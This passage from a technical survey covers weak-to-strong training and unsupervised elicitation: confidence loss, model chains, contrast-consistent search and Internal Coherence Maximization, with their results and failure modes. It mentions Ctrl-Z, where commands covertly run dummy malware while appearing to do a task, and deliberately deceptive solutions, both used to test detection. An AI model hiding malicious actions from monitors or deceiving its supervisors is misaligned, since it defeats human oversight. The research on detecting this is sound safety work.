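Jeon and colleagues found that the effect of the confidence loss depended on the type of task. It raised PGR from 0.61 to 0.68 on ordinary photographs, but raised average PGR only from 0.02 to 0.03 on photographs of a kind unfamiliar to the teacher. On text, it did worse than direct training in six of seven comparisons, and the adaptive version did worse in all seven.

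Some of these drops look dramatic as PGRs. For a Llama student on familiar Amazon reviews, PGR fell from 0.31 to 0.17, but accuracy only went from 70.2% to 70.0%, because the teacher and ceiling were just 1.6 points apart. None of the six losses was larger than 0.6 points of accuracy. Still, there is no sign here of the large gains from 2023, even for a 70-billion-parameter medical model with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, where PGR was 0.17 with either method. (That model was answering questions from a different country's medical exams than those its teacher had trained on, which makes it a hard test.)

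### Chains of intermediate models

In the original study, the confidence loss was the best method only on language tasks. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, was the best on chess. It mainly assumes that several small steps in model size lose less than one big step.

In an invented example, a teacher solves 20% of chess puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each model trains the next with a PGR of 0.4, the three models reach 28%, 41% and 56%, and the last one recovers 0.61 of the gap between the original teacher and its own ceiling. If the original teacher trains the largest model directly with a PGR of only 0.1, that model reaches 26%.

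Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern on chess. As students got larger, accuracy levelled off with direct training but kept rising with a chain. Each step of the chain used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles, so the chain used more data overall, although the final student trained on the same number of puzzles either way.

They attribute the poor results elsewhere to the fact that, on language tasks and reward modelling, PGR did not fall as the gap grew, so small steps had no advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the example above the chain would still come out ahead if the big step also had a PGR of 0.4. Direct training would then bring the largest model to only 44%. But this arithmetic assumes that a student's labels are as useful as those of an ordinary teacher with the same accuracy. They may be less useful, because the errors that remain after the first step are the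 ones a pretrained model learns easily, and the next model is likely to learn them too. The failure of EleutherAI's strong-to-strong training fits this explanation.

Later results are also mixed. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a chain raised average PGR from 0.02 to 0.07 on unfamiliar images, more than the confidence loss did. On ordinary photographs it lowered PGR from 0.61 to 0.55, and on text it beat direct training in only one of seven comparisons. The chess chain that Uzunoğlu and colleagues built with Qwen3 could improve little on direct training, which was already close to the ceiling.

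### Finetuning on task text first

For reward modelling, the best method in the original study was to finetune the student on unlabelled text from the task before training it on weak labels, to make the relevant concept more salient. An earlier experiment found that a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive or negative.

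Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations in their preference data. They included every reply, even the worst-rated ones, and ignored which replies people had preferred, so the text did not reveal the preference labels. They then trained the student on the weak labels as usual. The extra round of training raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, and PGR also improved when the teacher got the same extra round.

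Stopping training at the best moment gave a further benefit. With both, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, similar to direct training on the other tasks, but choosing that moment requires correct labels.

The method assumes that the unlabelled text makes the intended concept stand out more than competing ones, which nothing in the training objective guarantees. It makes no assumption about the weak labels. Chatbot replies differ in length and tone as well as quality, and a model that learns to predict them could come to represent any of these more clearly. There may also have been some leakage, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies and the student could have learned good answers from them. Those answers would not be available in the situation the experiment is meant to simulate, where no one can supply better answers than the student's own. Burns and colleagues suggest ruling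 this out by collecting replies only from weaker models, but they did not run that experiment.

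## Can a strong model be trained without any weak labels?

On several standard tasks, unsupervised elicitation works about as well as finetuning on correct labels, even though the strong base model produces all the training labels itself. The model can't copy a weak teacher's errors because there is no teacher. But it can only use concepts it learned in pretraining, and it gets no outside signal about which of those concepts the researchers want.

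### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

The simplest methods only change the prompt. In the original weak-to-strong study, the zero-shot prompt for science questions was an instruction to output 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Few-shot prompting puts labelled examples before the question, and the model can infer the task and the answer format from them.

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers tested prompting on seven of their language tasks, both with no examples and with five correctly labelled ones. Most models did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply with size. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with finetuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. Five examples with weak labels worked less well. Even so, the largest students did at least as well with them as with ordinary finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with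 the confidence loss generally did better still.

In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without finetuning. The chess prompts contained only the moves that had led to the position, which is the same format as the games in the pretraining data.

Prompting may look better in these tests than it would on tasks beyond human ability. The pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the test datasets, and the researchers suspect this helps prompting more than finetuning.

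Zero-shot accuracy also depends on things unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, corrected for this by moving the cutoff until half of the predictions fell on each side. This raised average accuracy across five models from 62.8% to 67.2%. Like the half-and-half threshold in the confidence loss, the correction assumes balanced classes.

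### Finetuning on the model's own answers

The next step is to finetune a copy of the strong model on its own zero-shot answers. This is direct training with those answers in place of the weak labels. Wen and colleagues used this method as the unsupervised baseline in their comparison at Anthropic.

A strong model trained on its own answers would gain nothing if it fitted them perfectly. As with a weak teacher's labels, the benefit comes from averaging out errors that are close to random, such as misjudgements caused by how a question happens to be worded.

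The method also needs reasonably good zero-shot answers to start from. Wen and colleagues found the same limit in a more elaborate technique that relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. The technique still worked when moved from chat preferences to mathematics, but it failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

Researchers can improve the labels before training by removing contradictions. In Alpaca, a dataset that pairs each user request with two replies, the model separately scores the claim that reply A is better and the claim that reply B is better. If it is biased towards "true", it may label both claims true. Marking only the higher-scoring claim as true removes the contradiction. This also cancels the bias if it raises both scores equally. Similarly, in the version of GSM8K that these studies use, the model scores proposed solutions, and two solutions to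 the same problem with different final answers cannot both be right.

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that finetuning on zero-shot answers corrected in this way worked almost as well as finetuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

### Few-shot prompts with random or self-made labels

Few-shot examples can help even when their labels are random. Shrivastava and colleagues drew examples from the training set, randomly labelled half "true" and half "false", and put them in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy to within one point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Four examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Presumably the examples show the model what sort of claim to judge and which words to answer with, and it can judge the claims without correct labels.

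On GSM8K, however, accuracy with random labels peaked at about 61%, while correct labels took it to about 68%. To close this gap, the researchers replaced the random labels with the model's own predictions and repeated the process:

1. The model labels a random part of the training set zero-shot.
2. The researchers draw eight of these predictions, four "true" and four "false", and put them in a prompt. With this prompt, the model labels another part of the training set.
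3. They put up to 128 of the new labels in a longer prompt, and the model answers the test questions.

Bootstrapping here involves only one model, unlike the chains of increasingly large models in the 2023 study. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correct labels. Results on GSM8K didn't improve much until the second round, and there was little room for improvement on Alpaca. Keeping only the model's most confident predictions at each round helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but made little difference after further rounds.

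In a finetuning version, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated parameters. After three passes through the training set, it answers the test questions without any examples in the prompt.

### Contrast-consistent search

The methods described so far rely on the model's output, which can be false even when its internal activations contain the right answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead searches the activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values.

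1. Researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no".
2. They run both through the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. From each "yes" statement's activations they subtract the average over all "yes" statements, and they do the same for the "no" statements. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the word "yes" or "no" itself.
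4. They train a linear probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ that the "yes" statement is true and $p^-$ that the "no" statement is true. The model itself doesn't change.

The probe's loss, averaged over all questions, is

$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the second term penalises it. A pair with $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while a pair with both probabilities at 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which comes to 0.85 for the first pair.

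The CCS loss uses no correct labels, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. A probe that called every true statement false and every false one true would be just as consistent and confident. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires correct labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle the question without labels.

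Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting with the adjusted cutoff and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. It therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe. Results varied widely between models. Compared with zero-shot prompting, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for one model and lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for another.

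A better argument for CCS comes from a test with misleading prompts. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, and for a model called UnifiedQA this lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (Most of the other models were not misled in the first place, and the researchers suspect that the prefix may have hurt UnifiedQA just by being unusual.)

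CCS needs a model that computes whether a statement is true while processing it and represents the result along one direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS also implicitly assumes that truth is the most salient difference left within the pairs after step 3. This was often the case in the 2022 tests, where taking the direction along which the pairs varied most, without a consistency loss, gave 70.1% accuracy.

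The subtraction in step 3 causes trouble when the classes are uneven, as Canavan and colleagues note. It gives both kinds of statement the same average activations, so a linear probe must give both the same average log-odds of being true. But if the probe treats the two statements in a pair as exact opposites, one average must also be the negative of the other, so both must be zero. If nine out of ten correct answers are "no" and the probe gives each of those questions log-odds of −2 for "yes", it would have to give the tenth log-odds of +18 to bring the average to zero.

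### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset jointly. Wen and colleagues argue that a rule about negation is not enough, because many prominent features other than truth also satisfy it. They therefore look for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of labelled examples, the score is

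$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

For each example $x_i$, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and read off the probability the model assigns to the label $y_i$. They call this part of the score mutual predictability.

Suppose there are four claims, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three. The sum of the logarithms is −0.42. If one label is flipped, its probability might fall to 0.1, and the other three might each fall to 0.7 because the examples no longer fit a single rule. The sum is then −3.37, so the first set of labels scores higher.

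A set in which every label is "true" would also be very predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The penalty is small, however. $\alpha$ is usually 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in the sum of logarithms. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and their search removes them separately.

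Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question, since 1,000 yes-or-no examples have $2^{1000}$ of them. The search builds up one set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example. The search favours unlabelled ones that could contradict an existing label, but it can also return to one it has already labelled.
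3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score. This can overturn an older label.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it went up, keep the change. If it went down by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
6. Lower the temperature $T$ a little and return to step 2.

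The search uses simulated annealing. The temperature starts at 10, where the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the temperature is about 1.3 and the search accepts such a change about 2% of the time. This lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on, while later it mostly accepts improvements.

With no starting labels, the model has too little context to infer the task and does hardly better than chance. But starting with random or zero-shot labels for the whole dataset often traps the search in a bad solution. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

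Once the search is finished, the researchers finetune the base model on the labels or use them as examples in a long prompt.

### What Wen and colleagues found

The second version of the paper compares finetuning on ICM's labels with several alternatives. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the answers or labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
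|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Finetuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Finetuning on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Finetuning on human or correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

The labels in the last row are correct for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca, one crowdworker labelled each pair, while the test labels are the majority view of four people. So on Alpaca, the model's own labels made better training data than the crowdworkers' labels.

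In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators got 60% right. Prompting the model with ICM's labels gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for correct labels. This test is the closest to supervising a superhuman model, because the model could do the task much better than the human annotators.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether other labels of the same accuracy would work as well as ICM's. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched. In long prompts, these labels worked considerably worse than ICM's. Random errors were the least harmful kind in the 2023 experiments, where the student trained on many examples and the errors averaged out. A prompt holds far fewer examples, so random errors there probably obscure the rule that the examples are meant to convey, whereas ICM's mistakes are at least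 consistent with how the model already represents the task.

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. The original search was too slow for this and needed all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt, so they measured predictability by finetuning instead. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, used it to relabel the part left out, and repeated this for every part. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in.

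This gave them labels for 5,000 pairs of replies, marking which reply in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' replies, and the two assistants did equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

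The judge was itself a reward model, so the result shows how closely the two assistants match Anthropic's existing standard, and people might have ranked them differently. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, summarises the first version of the work, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the unsupervised assistant outperformed the one trained on human labels.

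### What these methods assume

All of these methods work only if the intended concept is salient, meaning that the base model already represents it and that the model's own answers agree on it rather than on some other concept.

Wen and colleagues designed a task to violate the assumption. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgement of a poem's quality doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. A few correctly labelled examples would have provided at least some evidence of the rule.

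*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formalises the assumption. It defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under the pretrained model, where each answer depends on the ones before it. ICM's score differs slightly because each label depends on all the others. Repeated self-labelling roughly samples from the same joint distribution.

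In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with all four combinations equally common at 17.5%. For burgers alone, mustard (35%) is more likely than mayonnaise (30%), and for fries alone, so is ketchup. But mayonnaise on both (30%) is more likely than mustard with ketchup (17.5%). Zero-shot prompting picks each answer separately, while coherence-based methods look for the most likely combination.

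The paper also shows why a good pretrained model matters. Let $B$ be the number of bits needed to write down all the correct answers using the model's predictions as a code. The more natural the correct answers are to the model, the smaller $B$ is. If a method balances coherence against fit to $N$ correct labels, then with high probability and leaving out small terms,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{B/N}$$

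With 10,000 correct labels, the theorem guarantees about 80% accuracy if $B$ is 100 and only 37% if $B$ is 1,000. The theorem requires correct labels, but Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the result carries over to methods that use none.

A supervisor still has to check which concept the model used. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which replies follow them, and then check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

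### How far simple methods get

Much of ICM's success does not depend on its elaborate search. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same datasets to test simpler parts of ICM, including random few-shot labels, repeated self-labelling and the removal of contradictions. These experiments have no weak teacher, so the table gives recovery over the untrained student. The ceiling is a long prompt with correct labels for prompting, and training on correct labels for finetuning.

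| Method | Recovery with prompting | Recovery with iterative finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated self-labelling without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Self-labelling and removing contradictions contributed the most. Neither directly optimises mutual predictability, although self-labelling probably increases it because the model conditions each new label on earlier ones.

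The simple methods also need far less computation. ICM recomputes the probability of every label in the set to evaluate one change, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with ICM and the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Repeated self-labelling labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the settings that its developers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. A supervisor without correct labels could not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original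 findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. The general result seems solid because simpler methods come close to it, but the search procedure may be fragile.

The prompts in ICM's code ended with a space, which makes the original numbers harder to interpret. Llama models normally treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so after a trailing space they are more likely to predict a number than a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. Wen and colleagues had cited low zero-shot scores as a sign that the model hadn't memorised the test data, but the prompt format may partly explain those scores.

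The other problem affects TruthfulQA in both studies. The rule for contradictions there uses the correct labels, because it requires two answers to a question to get the same label if their correct labels are the same. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forces the model to label these all true or all false. If the model confidently labels London false, the rule leads it to label the others correctly too.

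### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

These high recovery figures come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the finetuning with about 30,000. Correct labels now gave roughly 10 points more accuracy than before. The unsupervised methods gained less and in most cases nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start prevented the collapse but still brought no benefit from the larger set. (They did not test ICM at this size.)

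Their explanation is that the larger runs teach the model something new. With 2,000 examples, correct labels mostly show the model what the task is, and its own labels can do that nearly as well, even when many of them are wrong. With 30,000, correct labels can also fix the model's mistakes or teach it annotator preferences it could not have guessed, which its own labels cannot do.

The recovered fraction therefore depends on how much the ceiling model has learned. In an invented example, an untrained model scores 50% and unsupervised training brings it to 70%. If training on a small set of correct labels gives a ceiling of 71%, recovery is 0.95. If a larger set raises the ceiling to 81%, recovery drops to 0.65, even though the student hasn't changed. Both ceilings are valid, but the lower one is closer to what the model could already do, while the higher one is closer to what it could do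 with perfect supervision, which nobody could provide for a superhuman model.

The reward models that Wen and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 of Sonnet's own labels scored 6 points higher on a standard benchmark than the one trained on 512 human labels. The one trained on 5,000 human labels scored higher still, and it reached 66% on two difficult parts of the benchmark where most of the reward models were close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on Haiku's own labels worked slightly better than training on the same number of human labels.

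He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. One popular method samples many solutions to a problem and rewards those that reach the most common answer. Others reward the model for being confident. The paper shows that all of these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences. For example, a model might answer three problems correctly in 70%, 60% and 20% of its attempts. On each problem, most of its other attempts give the same wrong answer. Complete sharpening would make the model always right on the first two problems and always wrong on the third. Its average accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%, even though its accuracy on the third problem would fall from 20% to zero.

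In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method of this kind, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. The collapse did not occur with small datasets. Gains lasted longer when the reward came from outside the model's own preferences, for example on tasks where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

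Shrivastava and colleagues used the usual undemanding test datasets, and they caution that the same methods do significantly worse in more realistic tests.

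## When does training without weak labels teach the wrong thing?

Training without weak labels teaches the wrong thing when the model's most coherent set of answers follows something other than the truth. A base model has learned what many groups of people believe, and a group's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts. A method that selects answers only for consistency may therefore select a group's beliefs instead of the facts.

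### Coherence and truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite values. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can do this perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the "no" statement the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always certain, so its loss is zero. The theorem only establishes that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activations.

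The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell the two words apart instead. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice about whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion. (They may only have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion, which isn't the review's sentiment either.) A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

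In another experiment, the model had to infer what Alice would say. The prompt showed her naming the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. The rest mostly got companies right, even though all the probes were identical except for their random starting values.

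Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has argued that a model should have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that the list could be long because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and individual celebrities helps a model predict text from the internet.

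Pretraining doesn't necessarily favour truth over a consistent falsehood either. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov then measured the probability each model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59%. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule, models of four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models are tiny and did favour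 the truth over one other false rule.

Coherence can still be useful evidence. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the judge. The judge assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this separated the two kinds much better. The deceptive solutions probably each contained a different mistake, with no rule connecting them. A false belief that many people share would be harder to catch this way.

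### Datasets that make elicitation harder

Canavan and colleagues built datasets for three conditions that real applications are likely to meet and the usual benchmarks avoid.

| Condition | Dataset | Task |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more prominent than truth | GSM8K, with an irrelevant feature added to the prompt | Choose the correct one of two solutions |
| | LIAR, political statements from a fact-checking site | Judge whether a statement is factually correct, whatever its political leaning |
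| | Civil Comments, comments from news sites | Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit, whether or not it is toxic |
| Unbalanced classes | GSM8K, with 0% to 100% correct solutions in the training set | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| | Ctrl-Z, sequences of computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% of them safe | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
| Questions with no answer the model could know | GSM8K solutions mixed with political opinions | Judge the arithmetic confidently and stay unsure about the politics |

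The experiments tested prompting with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, and with examples labelled by repeated self-labelling. They also included CCS and a probe that uses the first principal component, the direction along which the pairs of activations vary most. An easy-to-hard probe learned from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes that used correct labels for the task itself served as ceilings. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 70 billion, or both, depending on the dataset.

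The researchers used correct labels to decide which of an unsupervised probe's two groups to label true, as in the original CCS tests. A real supervisor couldn't provide this small amount of help.

Several of the results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the true claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUROC the same, so it doesn't measure confidence or whether anyone knows where to put the cutoff between true and false.

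### When another feature is more prominent

In the main GSM8K test, the prompt said a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than grammar is.

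The LIAR results are more worrying because the distracting feature was already in the data, not added for the experiment. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers correctly followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. On Civil Comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, all methods except repeated self-labelling tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness or better. A clear instruction was therefore not enough to select the intended concept.

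### When nearly all examples belong to one class

Unbalanced training data hurt performance on GSM8K less than the mathematics of CCS would suggest. When every training solution was wrong, CCS and the principal-component probe did about as well as with balanced data, or better. This surprised the researchers, because subtracting the averages should then remove information about truth as well as about the words "yes" and "no". When every training solution was correct, both probes did significantly worse, as expected.

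GPT-4o mini wrote the commands in Ctrl-Z, either to complete a system administrator's task or to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The share of safe commands did not affect this probe because it was trained on statements about numbers.

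Even with an AUROC of 0.87, a person would have to check many safe sequences to find a malicious one. If one sequence in 100 is malicious and the person starts with the most suspicious, on average about 13 safe sequences will come before the malicious one. With an AUROC of 0.67, about 33 will.

In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. They attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

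### When there is no answer to know

The last dataset combined GSM8K solutions with opinions such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct arithmetic very high scores, wrong arithmetic very low ones, and political opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measure this with *relative confidence*. If $G$ is the set of scores on arithmetic and $P$ the set on politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, then

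$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

In an invented example, half the arithmetic scores are 2 and half are −2, so their variance is 4. If the political scores are all ±0.5, relative confidence is $2/2.125 = 0.94$. If they are also ±2, it is 0.5. If they are 3.5 and 4.5 in equal numbers, with the same spread as ±0.5 but centred on 4, it is 0.33. A low value can therefore mean that the method is as confident about politics as about arithmetic, or that it has sorted the examples by subject.

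Some methods separated right from wrong arithmetic with an AUROC of over 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Even at 0.6, the arithmetic scores would be spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones if both had the same mean. CCS failed by mostly separating arithmetic from politics. Repeated self-labelling judged the arithmetic well, but Canavan and colleagues found that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervisor who checked only the arithmetic would not have noticed this.

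### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to fix these problems by combining many predictors and by adding labelled easy examples.

For the first remedy, they summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components. They hoped that at least one probe would track the truth even if the most prominent one didn't. Each new probe's scores were added if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the training examples, and subtracted otherwise. For the second, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus an ordinary supervised loss on the number statements. They also combined the two ideas by weighting each probe in a group by its AUROC on the number statements.

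Combining principal components helped on LIAR, where every other method's answers followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, but it did not solve the same problem on Civil Comments. When the Ctrl-Z training set contained mostly safe commands, neither remedy matched the plain easy-to-hard probe with the larger model. Neither fixed the overconfidence about politics. The version that weighted principal components by their performance on easy examples also ranked the arithmetic examples less accurately than it should have.

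The weighting may have been too gentle. The formula gives a probe that ranks the easy examples perfectly about 148 times the weight of one that does no better than chance. If the other 127 probes in a group are all at chance, together they still hold almost half the total weight. The researchers tried rescaling the probes so that none dominated just because its scores varied more, but this made results worse on GSM8K with the professor's opinion.

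Canavan and colleagues tested no finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they replaced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) with repeated self-labelling, which takes less compute. So the study doesn't establish how badly finetuning on a model's own answers would do on these datasets, although such finetuning would start from the same kind of answers. They also acknowledge that mixing school arithmetic with politics is unrealistic and made it easy to sort examples by subject.

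They worry more that such failures may go unnoticed. Someone might use unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. There would be no correct labels to test it against, and good results on GSM8K would be little evidence that it worked.

### When the right answer is disputed

Moral questions are a harder case because people disagree about which labels are correct. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM to label moral judgements with four open base models. They tested it on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements about everyday behaviour. ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. For three of the four models, finetuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than finetuning on human labels.

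Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark organised by moral theory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a particular group of people. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes ambiguous items, for example those on which fewer than four out of five annotators agreed. The results are good evidence that base models represent what such annotators agree on. But they don't show what ICM would do with a question that divides people. Given the political opinions above, it might consistently take one side.

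Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements, each attributing one of 38 human rights to one of 213 groups. The base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases with zero-shot prompting and 4.1% with ICM. However, the lower failure rate is weak evidence of less bias, because the desired answer is always "true" and a method that labelled everything "true" would get a perfect score. ICM is prone to giving every example the same label, and almost always did so on the Alpaca dataset when Wen and colleagues removed its rule against contradictions.

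### What a few weak labels could add

If unsupervised elicitation produces several coherent sets of answers, a weak teacher could help choose between them. The student would never train on the weak labels, so it couldn't learn the teacher's individual errors.

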